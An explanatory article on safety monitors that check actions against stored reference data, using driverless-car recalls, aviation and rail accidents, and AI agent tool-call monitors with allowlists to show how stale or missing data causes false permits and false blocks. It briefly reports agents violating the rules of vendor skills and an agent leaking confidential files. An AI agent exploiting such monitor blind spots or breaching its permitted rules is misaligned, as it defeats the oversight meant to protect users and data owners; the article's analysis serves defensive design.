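# When a safety monitor's reference data is out of date or wrong

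## What does a safety monitor check an action against?

A runtime monitor checks a system's actions while the system operates, and can allow, change or block them. Driverless cars carry monitors that test a planned path before the car follows it. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands and operate other software on someone's behalf, increasingly work under monitors that test each command before it runs. Many of these monitors need more than live observation, so they compare the action with reference data, which is facts or rules stored beforehand, such as a map, a company policy, a list of permitted commands or a record that a manager approved a payment. If the reference data is out of date or wrong, a monitor can work exactly as designed and still let a dangerous action through or stop a harmless one.

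### One check, step by step

Engineers of driverless cars usually separate the software that proposes a path (the planner) from the software that checks it (the checker). The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a series of positions and speeds for the next several seconds. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has documentation detailed enough to follow a single check from start to finish.

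Autoware's *Lane Departure Checker* tests whether the car will leave its lane. When it receives a trajectory, it reads the car's current position and motion, the stored map and the route. It places the car's outline along the path that the control software predicts the car will follow, widens the outline to allow for uncertainty in the car's position, and reports whether any part of it falls outside the mapped lane.

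Monitors differ in what they do when an action fails a check. *Mosaic* (2026) combines several planners and checks their proposed commands with one shared verifier. If the verifier predicts a collision that would be the car's fault, it discards the command and the system moves to the next best option. When a trajectory could break a safety property, *REDriver* (2024) edits it before the control software turns it into braking and steering. Autoware's *Planning Validator*, the last module to run before control, has three settings for an invalid trajectory. It can pass the trajectory on unchanged, repeat the last valid one, or repeat the last valid one while braking gently. By default, it passes the invalid trajectory on unchanged and publishes an error message.

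The checker is kept separate from the planner because a planner, especially a learned one, is hard to verify in full, while a checker can be much smaller. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposed a monitor that, together with the sensor hardware and low-level controls, would form a small trusted base for the safety of the whole car. Autoware's *Planning component design* keeps validation independent of the planning modules so that the car retains a minimum level of safety when developers change the planner. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add a third part, a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state when the checker rejects the plan. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driverless-taxi company Waymo describes its separate onboard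 validation layer, which verifies the trajectories that its generative driving model produces, but does not say which stored data, if any, that layer consults.

Separate programs can still depend on the same data. In Autoware, the planner takes lane shapes and traffic rules from the stored map, and the validator receives the same map. A wrong map used by both is a common-cause failure, which means one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

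### The list behind the reference monitor

Computer security has used a similar arrangement for half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access something against "a list of authorized types of reference" for that user. The list can be a table in which each row is a user or program, each column is a file, device or another program, and each cell lists the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute.

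Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, set three requirements for a monitor. It must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. A monitor could meet all three and still enforce a table of authorizations full of mistakes. Anderson treated the table as the job of a separate authorization mechanism, which represents each user's clearance and need to know. Because he expected authorizations to "change frequently", he thought the programs for maintaining them would probably belong in the protected core of the system. That protection keeps intruders away from the table, but it doesn't help when an honest administrator forgets to remove someone who has changed jobs.

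Monitors for AI agents descend directly from this design. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes the cycle formally. The agent issues a tool call *t*, a request to run software, while its environment is in state *s*. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would result, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ is a model of what each tool does. A policy function Π then maps *s′* to "allow" or "block". If the result is "allow", the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. If it is "block", the monitor discards *s′* and sends the agent feedback so that it can try something else. The paper's threat model assumes that an attacker cannot modify the policy, which does not imply that the policy is correct.

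### Why store the data at all

Stored data can cause trouble, but it can also cover what live observation misses. For driverless cars, the main source of stored data is the high-definition (HD) map, which details lanes, road edges, crossings and traffic rules. He, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification*, give the example of a sharp curve after an uphill stretch. The hill can hide the curve from the car's forward cameras, but a car with a map can slow down earlier. Bad weather and limited sensor range leave similar gaps. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, mention that a map can also confine the car to a set of legal "rails" through otherwise open space.

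Legal rules can be harder to detect than the road itself. Waymo (2020) described San Francisco's Safety Zones, where buses and streetcars pick up passengers. A car may not exceed 10 mph when passing a bus stopped in one, unless a sign sets another limit. Waymo encodes the zones in its map so that its cars obey this rule. The map also records stop signs on crossing streets, which helps the car predict what drivers there will do. Waymo still maps each new area, down to curbs and crosswalks, before its cars start driving there.

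A safety monitor can check its record of some facts against its sensors, as when a hidden curve in the road eventually comes into view. Sensors can't detect an unsigned speed limit or an owner's intention. Solko-Breslin and colleagues imagine an agent that emails contracts to an outside vendor and accidentally shares confidential files that the vendor isn't authorized to receive. Reading the files more carefully may not show who is allowed to have them, because somebody decided that and the monitor has only a record of the decision. That record can be checked only with the person or institution that made the rule.

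### Four ways the data can be wrong

Outdated data, also called stale data, was correct when someone recorded it but no longer matches the world. Erroneous data was wrong from the start. Incomplete data omits something that matters. Misapplied data is correct, but the monitor uses it for the wrong place, time, version or subject. The distinction matters mostly for repair. Replacing the monitor's copy with a fresh one can fix stale data, but not an error that is also in the master copy. Fixing misapplied data means changing how the monitor looks it up.

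Any of these failures can cause a false permit, in which the monitor allows an action it should have blocked, or a false block, in which it blocks an action it should have allowed. In one simple check, the monitor allows a path only if it stays inside a lane that the map marks as open.

| Map data | How a false permit arises | How a false block arises |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A road crew closed the lane this morning, and the map still has it as open. | The crew reopened the lane yesterday, and the map still has it as closed. |
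| Erroneous | The mapmaker drew the lane a metre too wide, over the curb. | The mapmaker drew the lane a metre too narrow, so a good path crosses the line. |
| Incomplete | The map lacks a traffic island that stands in the lane. | The map lacks a turning lane that has existed for years. |
| Misapplied | The monitor uses the morning direction of a reversible lane in the evening. | The monitor applies the edge of an overpass to the road beneath it. |

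Autoware's *Boundary Departure Checker*, for example, tests whether the car's outline will cross a road edge that it must not cross, and rates the danger partly by stopping distance. At 50 km/h, its default settings (a one-second delay, then braking that builds up to 4 metres per second squared) imply a stopping distance of about 43 metres, so a path that crosses an edge 40 metres ahead counts as critical. But by default it checks only map lines tagged "road_border". If an edge lacks that tag, the documented result is "Evaluated as safe" however close the car is, so one missing tag is enough to cause a false permit. The checker also ignores edges far above or below the car, so that it doesn't misapply the edges of an overpass to the car's own road and raise a false alarm.

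A lane closure at a construction zone can make a map either stale or incomplete. If the map marks the lane as open, that entry goes stale when the crew puts out the cones. If the map has no field for temporary closures, its data is better described as incomplete, and faster updates will not fix the problem until someone adds the field.

Counting the two mistakes also takes care. Salako and Muhammad describe an invented log in which a monitor returns either "allow" or "intervene" and an analyst later decides which answer was right. In one entry, the car is travelling at 14.5 metres per second, 20.9 metres from another object and closing at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor allows the plan when it should have intervened, which is a false permit. False blocks are harder to establish because the intervention changes what happens next. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was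 necessary, so the analyst has to rely on a model to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the map is often an allowlist, a list of commands, sites, tools or files that the agent may use without asking again. Suppose the list permits uploads to a supplier's website. The entry is outdated if the company has since ended the contract, and erroneous if someone mistyped the address. The list is incomplete if it permits the site but omits the rule that customer records must stay in-house. It is misapplied if the approval covered one project and the monitor uses it for another. Written rules for agents do contain such defects. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 216 runs of agent "skills", which are packaged instructions and tools from vendors, against the rules that came with them. They confirmed violations in 34 runs. Among these, they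 found a defect in NVIDIA's own specifications, involving how several skills combine, which the maintainer acknowledged.

### Other faults with the same result

A safety monitor can reach a wrong verdict even when its reference data is correct, because a sensor fault can make the live observation wrong. For example, if a faulty position reading puts a car a metre to the left of where it is, the monitor will misjudge the car's distance from the lane edge even with an accurate map, so better maps would not help.

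The rule that combines the data and the observation can also be poor even when both are sound. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier scores two messages for sensitive content, at 0.45 and 0.25, and an agent is trying to send text based on both to an outside service. A rule that blocks only when a single message reaches 0.50 allows the agent to send the text, though the chance that at least one message is sensitive could be as high as 0.70, the sum of the two scores. Updating the scores would not help, because they are already sound.

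If the monitor's software crashes, it returns no verdict, and the designers must have decided in advance whether the action goes ahead without one. A crash tends to be noticeable, but wrong reference data usually leaves no such trace because the check still finishes and produces an ordinary answer. Lambert and Hays warn that a car which treats its map as a hard constraint may make "confident but incorrect assumptions" about its surroundings. Designers sometimes protect against old live data. Autoware's validator, for example, discards traffic-light readings after half a second, but its own list of settings contains no age limit for the map.

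These faults can look alike from outside the car. A car that drives into a closed lane may have had an old map, missed the cones, or detected the cones but followed a rule that gave the map priority. To find out which, an investigator needs the car's map version, the sensor record from that moment, and the monitor's verdict. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that keeps the software version and synchronized inputs for every verdict, though they concede that this is not always practicable. Public filings on driverless-car incidents seldom include this much detail.

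## What happened when driverless cars met closed lanes and unmapped obstacles?

Much of the public record on driverless-car faults in the United States comes from recall reports. When a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, federal rules require it to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a short report on the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. Waymo owns all of its cars, so it applies the remedies itself, mostly as updates. Four of its reports involve stored data. One concerns a pole that a car hit in 2024, and the others concern a flooded road and two series of incidents at closed freeway lanes, all in 2026.

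These reports are Waymo's own account, not an independent investigator's findings. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause of a defect blank in its reports on the flood and the spring freeway events, and the report on the pole has "NR", for "not reported". The reports are therefore better evidence of what the cars did, and what Waymo changed afterwards, than of why the cars did it.

### The 2024 pole collision

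On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision injured nobody and did some damage to the car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for a collision of this kind:

1. A pole or similar permanent object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the object and the drivable surface.
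2. The car's perception system gave the object a low "damage score".
3. The object lay in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of the harm that hitting the object would cause. The gap in the map was not enough to cause the collision by itself, because the car could have avoided the pole without the map's help if the perception system had rated the pole as dangerous. A rubbish bin beside the pole might also have prevented the collision by chance.

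This is the clearest case of faulty reference data among the four recalls, because Waymo recalled the map itself. It listed two defective components: the driving software before the 29 May release and the map before the 4 June update. It also wrote that its mapping work would ensure the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the map had not met them in at least some places. The missing edge made the map incomplete. The map could also have been out of date, if someone put up the pole after Waymo mapped the alley, but Waymo gives neither date.

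Waymo fixed both the map and the software. It began producing map updates on the day of the collision, and by 6 June all 672 affected cars were running the new map. The software update, which improved the response to poles, had reached every car by 3 June. Better software can help even near poles that the mapmakers have missed, which a corrected map can't do.

Waymo does not say whether a separate monitor checked the pullover before the car carried it out. If one did, and it used road edges from the same map, the missing edge would have been a common-cause failure. This is an inference from how such systems usually work.

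### The spring 2026 freeway events

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs and that the construction zones were "pre-planned". Its Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews such events, began meeting on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had operational measures in place, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

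The problem recurred in a different form a month later, on 18 May, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the adjacent lane as closed. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, as saying that the car "started freaking out" as it neared a merge. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, "considering these and other events", so Waymo's list of thirteen events may be incomplete.

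On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the ones capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. Waymo said the system was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It did not identify the other hazards or say which explanation applied to which car. Better detection of cones would help a car that had missed the construction zone, but it would do little for a car that had detected the cones but prioritized avoiding, say, a merging truck.

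The software remedy addressed both explanations. Waymo improved its cars' recognition of freeway construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. The updated cars also respond better to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and they slow down when they detect that they may be in one, which limits the harm if they have wrongly entered it. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

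Twelve of the thirteen events happened on two days. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next car is likely to mishandle it too. Waymo does not report whether the cars on each day encountered the same closure. If they did, a warning from the first car might have kept the others out, provided the fleet had somewhere to store it.

### What the fix for planned closures suggests

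Part of the remedy was outside the driving software. Waymo's first report to NHTSA, filed on 17 June, promised "additional operational protocols" without describing them. In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo said it had made operational changes that "better identify and mitigate potential entry into pre-planned construction zones". It had also expanded remote assistance, in which staff help a car from a distance, for cars that enter a freeway construction zone anyway.

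The location and hours of a pre-planned construction zone can be on record before work begins. The operational change most likely means that Waymo now does more to collect those records and uses them to keep cars away. If so, the information had not reached the Phoenix cars in a usable form in April. Waymo may have had no record of the closures (incomplete data), an old schedule (outdated data), or a correct schedule that it failed to match to the right ramp (misapplied data). Nothing in the report favours one of these explanations over the others. The change may be largely manual, with staff reading closure notices and ruling out ramps themselves.

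The signs at the ramp were the Phoenix cars' first chance to detect the closure, and stored closure data would have been a second. The only fault Waymo documents is that the cars did not recognize the signs.

The May events suggest a limit to this kind of fix. Waymo had lifted its April restriction once the new closure measures were in place, but seven cars still drove into lanes under construction. Waymo does not state whether the Bay Area work was planned in advance, or whether the April measures covered that stretch of freeway. Either way, advance records can't include a lane that a crew closes without notice after a crash, and a planned closure can start early or run late. Live feeds of work-zone data are meant to reduce this problem, but they have others.

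### The flooded road

On 20 April, the day the committee began reviewing the Phoenix events, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The road was in San Antonio, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026), and nobody was injured. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". It described the defect as a risk that its cars may slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. The car's live observation was good but its response was wrong, and nothing in the report suggests that the map was at fault.

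Waymo nevertheless used the map for the repair. On the same day, it used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the conditions in which the cars were approved to drive, excluding situations with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. In its acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA recorded the map update as part of an interim remedy and told Waymo that it still had to describe the final one.

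A restriction stored in a map can be deployed quickly. Waymo applied this one to every affected car on the day of the event, whereas a change to how the cars respond to water was still in development weeks later. But the restriction is also reference data that someone has to keep correct. If it leaves out a road that floods, a car there still depends on the same weak response to water, and a restriction that is too broad causes false blocks by keeping cars off dry roads.

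### The autumn events and the California restriction

Waymo cars kept entering closed lanes after the June software update. They were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to the recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had updated the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The three cars in the 9 November incidents drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. "Exposure" may mean that the update tried to keep cars away from closures, as the operational changes in June had done, but the phrase is too short to be sure.

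On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV cited three cars that "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These may be among the eight earlier incidents, or they may be the three events that Waymo dates to 9 November, so adding the DMV's count to Waymo's could count the same events twice.

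In another incident, highway patrol officers were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo car tried to overtake them. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly on the shoulder before the officers blocked its way. Updating a map would not have helped much. A rolling roadblock moves with the police cars and ends within minutes, so the car has to recognize it on the spot.

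Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had been offering them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year. Waymo's June report describes restrictions in April and May, so November was at least the third time in 2026 that it had limited freeway driving somewhere.

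On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. Press reports disagree about how many vehicles the one for closed freeway lanes (26E086) covers, but 4,488 is the better-supported figure. Rivers gives that number and includes both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Wilkins gives more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a single report of 3,871. That matches the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation systems, so someone probably carried it over by mistake.

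The other recall concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, which suggests that the car dropped an instruction that was still in force once it could no longer see the officer. This is almost the reverse of relying on an old map. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November.

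### Which fault does each report document?

The events fall into three groups. The car lacked stored information, failed to recognize the scene, or recognized a hazard but gave it the wrong priority or response.

| Event | Documented fault | Evidence about stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, Phoenix, May 2024 | Missing stored information, together with a low damage score from perception | Waymo recalled and corrected the map |
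| Ramp closures, Phoenix, April 2026 | Failure to recognize the signs | Later measures for planned closures suggest that closure data had been lacking |
| Flooded road, San Antonio, April 2026 | Wrong response to water that the car had detected | No map fault documented, but Waymo changed the maps as an interim remedy |
| Coned lanes, Bay Area, May 2026 | Wrong priority between hazards, failure to recognize the construction zone, or both | None specific to these events |
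| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Failure to recognize and avoid closed lanes | None in the published quotations |

The documented defects in the 2026 freeway events are failures of recognition and of priority. Waymo does not claim that a separate monitor relied on an outdated map, and its June report mentions neither a map nor a separate monitor. Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall report, so they are probably Waymo's.

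In 2024, Waymo listed the map as a defective component when it had contributed to a collision, but in June 2026 it listed only the driving system. This is weak evidence that Waymo did not consider the map defective this time, since the flood report also lists only the driving system, even though Waymo changed the maps as part of that remedy.

If Waymo's onboard validation layer checked the paths into the closed lanes, it allowed them, and those were false permits. A monitor that tests only for collisions could make this error even without an outdated map, because an empty closed lane is physically clear. To block the path, the monitor would need data showing that the lane was closed, either from a stored record or from live detection of the signs and cones. If that detection came from the same perception software the planner uses, the monitor would miss the closure whenever the planner did.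 This is all inference, since Waymo has not published what the layer checked in these cases.

### How dangerous were the closed-lane events?

The thirteen spring events led to no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and Waymo reported none for the eleven in autumn. In June the company called the problem "an area of improvement". In November it described the two recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". It also says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

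The DMV considered the same events "an imminent hazard to public safety" because, as Rivers quotes it, the cars kept entering active construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Its argument rests on the repeated entries and the people in the cars' way, so the DMV did not need a collision to reach that conclusion.

The two accounts are compatible. Zero collisions in 24 events is only partly reassuring, because even if the events were independent, the collision risk could be as high as about 12% per event, at 95% confidence. The events were probably not independent, because so many fell on the same days, so the record rules out even less. The 95% figure for serious crashes averages over all of Waymo's driving, so the cars could still be dangerous to road crews even if they are very safe on ordinary roads.

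The DMV has good reason to worry about recurrence. Waymo introduced closure measures after the Phoenix events, new software in June and another update on 6 November, and more cars entered closed lanes after each of them. The fixes may still have helped. Waymo itemized thirteen events over 38 days in spring and eleven over 40 days in autumn, but the fleet may have driven many more freeway miles in the second period. To tell whether the cars had improved, an outsider would need to know how many closures they met and handled correctly, and neither Waymo nor the DMV has published that number.

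The California restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane recall, and its interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. This works without a list of closures or the ability to recognize cones, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have been safe.

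## What have aviation and rail accidents shown about monitors with missing data?

Investigators of aviation and rail accidents can usually examine recorders, databases and design documents, so their reports trace the role of stored data in much more detail than Waymo's recall filings do. In three well-documented events, a safety monitor lacked an entry it needed: one for an island, one for a set of temporary speed limits and one for an airfield. Investigators found other causes in every case.

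### Rescue 116 and the missing island

On 14 March 2017, the Irish Coast Guard helicopter Rescue 116 was flying through darkness and poor weather to refuel at Blacksod, on Ireland's west coast. At 00:46, flying 200 feet above the sea, it struck Black Rock, an island 282 feet high. All four crew members died.

The helicopter carried an enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS), which compares the aircraft's GPS position with stored databases of terrain and obstacles. It displays the surrounding terrain on a cockpit screen and sounds an alert if the flight path leads into terrain or an obstacle. Neither the island's terrain nor its lighthouse was in the databases, according to *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR, Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland* (2021), the final report of Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU). FlightGlobal reported that the system issued no terrain alert as the helicopter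 approached.

During the descent, the commander asked the co-pilot to confirm that they were clear on both radar and EGPWS, and he did. About three minutes before the collision, he told her again that they were "clear ahead" on both. The helicopter was turning at the time, so the island may not have been ahead of it and the call may have been correct. But the crew were treating an empty screen as evidence of a clear path, and near Black Rock the EGPWS screen would have looked the same whether or not an island was there.

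The crew also had some live evidence. Less than a minute before the collision, an automatic voice called "Altitude, Altitude". The callout uses the measured height above the surface, not the terrain database, but the commander thought a small island at the next waypoint had triggered it. The winchman then saw an island directly ahead on an infrared camera and told her to turn right. The helicopter was rolling right when it hit.

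A complete database might not have produced a timely alarm. The crew had selected a low-altitude mode, which the operator allowed for search and rescue. This mode shortens the distance that the system looks ahead. That distance shrinks further below 100 knots, and the look-ahead function stops at 70 knots. The helicopter was flying at 77 knots. The missing data probably mattered more for the screen display, which could otherwise have shown high ground near the waypoint well before any alarm was due.

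Two other maps on board also omitted Black Rock, for different reasons. A laptop in the cabin held a detailed Ordnance Survey map that showed open water there. Ordnance Survey Ireland told the AAIU that the original request had been for maps to use inland and in mountains, so the data was arguably misapplied. When investigators later flew in another of the operator's helicopters, the cockpit's moving map stopped short of the island and showed the waypoint on a blank margin. The operator had no approval process for the data it loaded onto the moving map.

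The problem affected more than one manufacturer. Garmin warned customers in *TAWS/Terrain alerts near Blackrock Island, Ireland* (2017) that its own terrain database misrepresented some elevations on the island. A crew could have compared several electronic maps and found that they agreed, even though all of them were wrong. The operator's written route guide did list the terrain and lighthouse, at 310 feet, according to AIN's *Bad Night At Black Rock* (2022).

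Other pilots had noticed the omission years earlier. The Irish Times' *Concerns raised about warning system years before Rescue 116 crash* reports that in June 2013 one pilot emailed colleagues that the lighthouse was missing from the warning system and called it an "obvious hazard". Two days later, a pilot asked the manufacturer whether it could add a few missing islands and lighthouses. Nobody acted on a suggestion to warn the system's users. AIN reports that crews with recent local knowledge crossed Black Rock with plenty of height, sometimes at 900 feet or more, but the commander had not flown in the area for about 15 years.

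The AAIU points out that errors near airports tend to be found quickly because many operators fly the same approaches and report what they find. Only one operator used the route past Black Rock, which helps explain why the error could last. But the 2013 emails show that the main obstacle was getting the error corrected or passing on the warning after pilots had found it. Those pilots could not fix the database themselves, and their warning did not reach the crew who needed it.

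The AAIU attributed the accident to the crew's lack of terrain awareness, in the context of inadequate safety management at the operator. It made 42 safety recommendations, and an early one was for the operator to review its route guides, including their information on obstacle heights and the limits of the EGPWS database. The helicopter's flight manual already warned that the database omitted some obstacles and that pilots must not navigate by it. Training may have encouraged them to do so anyway, because the simulator lacked the moving map and some pilots told investigators that they filled the space by showing EGPWS on two screens.

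### The Cambrian Coast speed restrictions

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a control centre radios each train its permission to proceed and maximum speed. Equipment on the train shows the driver the limit and enforces it. Temporary speed restrictions have no trackside signs, so the train depends on the control centre's data.

Late on 19 October 2017, the computer that sends these messages restarted itself, as it was designed to do after a conflict over which train could use a stretch of track. It kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but not temporary ones. A separate server was supposed to send it a new copy of the temporary limits but didn't.

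The next morning, four trains ran without the seven temporary speed restrictions, which were meant to give people at level crossings time to see trains coming. One train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

The manufacturer, Ansaldo STS, had anticipated that the server might send the wrong data. The task required safety integrity level 4, on a scale of 1 to 4, but the server met only level 2. To compensate, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the server's screen with a printed list before they let trains run again. On 19 October the screen matched the list, green flags marked every restriction as in force, and the button for resuming service was active.

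The upload and the check on it had a common-cause failure because both depended on one part of the server's software, the "Operation thread", which sent the restrictions to the radio computer and updated the screen. When the thread stopped, the restrictions no longer went out and the screen kept showing those from before the restart. The signallers were comparing their list with old data, so even a careful check would have passed.

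The server's automatic health checks tested its connections to the radio computer and to the signallers' screen every half second. Both connections were working. Only the software between them had stopped, and nothing monitored it. RAIB concluded that either a separate path for the screen's data or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the loss.

Laboratory tests showed that the fault would have briefly displayed an "unknown exception" message on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The flags would also have returned all at once, whereas after a normal restart they return one by one as the server verifies each restriction. Signallers had no instruction to watch for this.

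The drivers were the last people who could have noticed that restrictions were missing. They receive weekly notices of temporary restrictions and must report any that don't appear on the cab display. Three drivers passed through the area without reporting anything, and the fourth reported a fault only after his train had gone through the restriction too fast. RAIB suggests that reliance on the display may override what drivers remember from the notices. It didn't treat the lack of reports from the first three drivers as a cause, because the system was supposed to be safe without their help.

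The approval process had also relied on information that went out of date. Much of the server's safety case came from a French high-speed line that was still in development. Before that line opened, its designers changed the radio computer so that temporary restrictions would survive a restart, because the French signallers had no screen on which to check them. The change happened to remove the weakness, but the independent assessor for the Welsh project had already accepted a review of the earlier French design. Ansaldo later saw no need to make the same change in Wales because it believed the signallers' check was reliable.

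The cause of the software failure remains uncertain, though RAIB thinks it was probably a corrupted database. While restoring service, staff deleted the database and let the logs be overwritten, so the investigation had to rely on a replica of the system in France.

Staff restored the restrictions by typing them in again and sending out a test train, whose driver confirmed that each one appeared in the cab. The control centre later replaced this procedure with a second restart and a check against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also began checking every day that the restrictions were being transmitted. RAIB made five recommendations, including a technical fix that would end the reliance on these procedures. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the rail regulator, lists that recommendation as closed, more than six years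 after the incident.

### The Smolensk terrain warnings

On 10 April 2010, a Polish Air Force Tupolev Tu-154M crashed while approaching Smolensk North airfield in Russia, killing all 96 people on board, including Poland's president, Lech Kaczyński. Visibility had fallen to 200 metres. The crew had asked to make a trial approach down to 100 metres and told the controller to expect them to climb away, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M 101, Saturday 10 April 2010*.

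The aircraft had a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), the type of system that includes EGPWS. SKYbrary's *T154, vicinity Smolensk Russian Federation, 2010* records that Smolensk North was not in the system's database. The system gave a "terrain ahead" warning at about 340 metres above the airfield and again at about 180 metres, then added "pull up" at 105 metres.

Every landing is a descent towards the ground, so a terrain-warning system needs runway locations to distinguish a landing from a crash. Without an entry for the Smolensk runway, the system would probably have sounded warnings on a correct approach there too. If this inference from how such systems work is right, the early alerts gave the crew little information about whether this approach was dangerous, even though the last one was justified.

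SKYbrary records no crew response to any of the alerts, but according to Flight Safety Foundation, the Polish investigators found that the co-pilot responded to an early one by resetting an altimeter to show a greater height and "fool the TAWS". A chart annexed to the Polish report, *Landing approach profile of Tu-154M aircraft tail number 101*, shows the change as 168 metres. If the Polish account is correct, the co-pilot treated the alert as a nuisance and silenced it by giving the monitor a false input, which also left an altimeter reading far too high in fog. In both accounts, the crew did not respond to the "pull up" warnings.

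The crew's other sources of height information also had problems. A radio altimeter measures the distance to the ground directly below, and the approach crossed a valley about a kilometre before the runway. FlightGlobal explains that radio altimeter readings can give a false impression of clearance where the ground rises sharply ahead.

The missing airfield was a small part of what went wrong. Lacagnina (2011) reports that Russian investigators called the failure to divert to another airport the immediate cause and also faulted the crew for descending below the decision height without seeing the ground. The Polish committee's contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, include poor crew training and a controller who wrongly confirmed that the aircraft was correctly positioned.

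False alarms from bad data were a known problem by 2008. AeroSafety World (2008) described research that traced many unwanted EGPWS alerts to operators who had not kept their systems up to date. Don Bateman of Honeywell, which makes EGPWS, told AIN (2008) that calculating the distance to terrain was easy and that the hard part was the database, which was "still not perfect–not even close".

### Why similar gaps caused opposite errors

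Black Rock and Smolensk North were both missing from a terrain-warning database, but the missing island made the monitor warn too little, while the missing airfield probably made it warn too much. The effect depends on what the missing entry would have done. An entry that marks a hazard or sets a limit restricts what the monitor allows, so losing it causes false permits, as also happened with the Cambrian restrictions. An entry that marks a runway lets the monitor accept some descents there, so losing it causes false alarms, or false blocks if the monitor can intervene. The same should be true of an AI agent's permissions, where losing a prohibition lets the agent do too much and losing an approval stops it from doing legitimate work.

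People notice false alarms, although they may silence the monitor instead of repairing its data. False permits are harder to find because the monitor produces no alert. The pilots who emailed in 2013 found one because they knew the coast, and the Cambrian driver's notices gave him information that did not pass through the faulty server.

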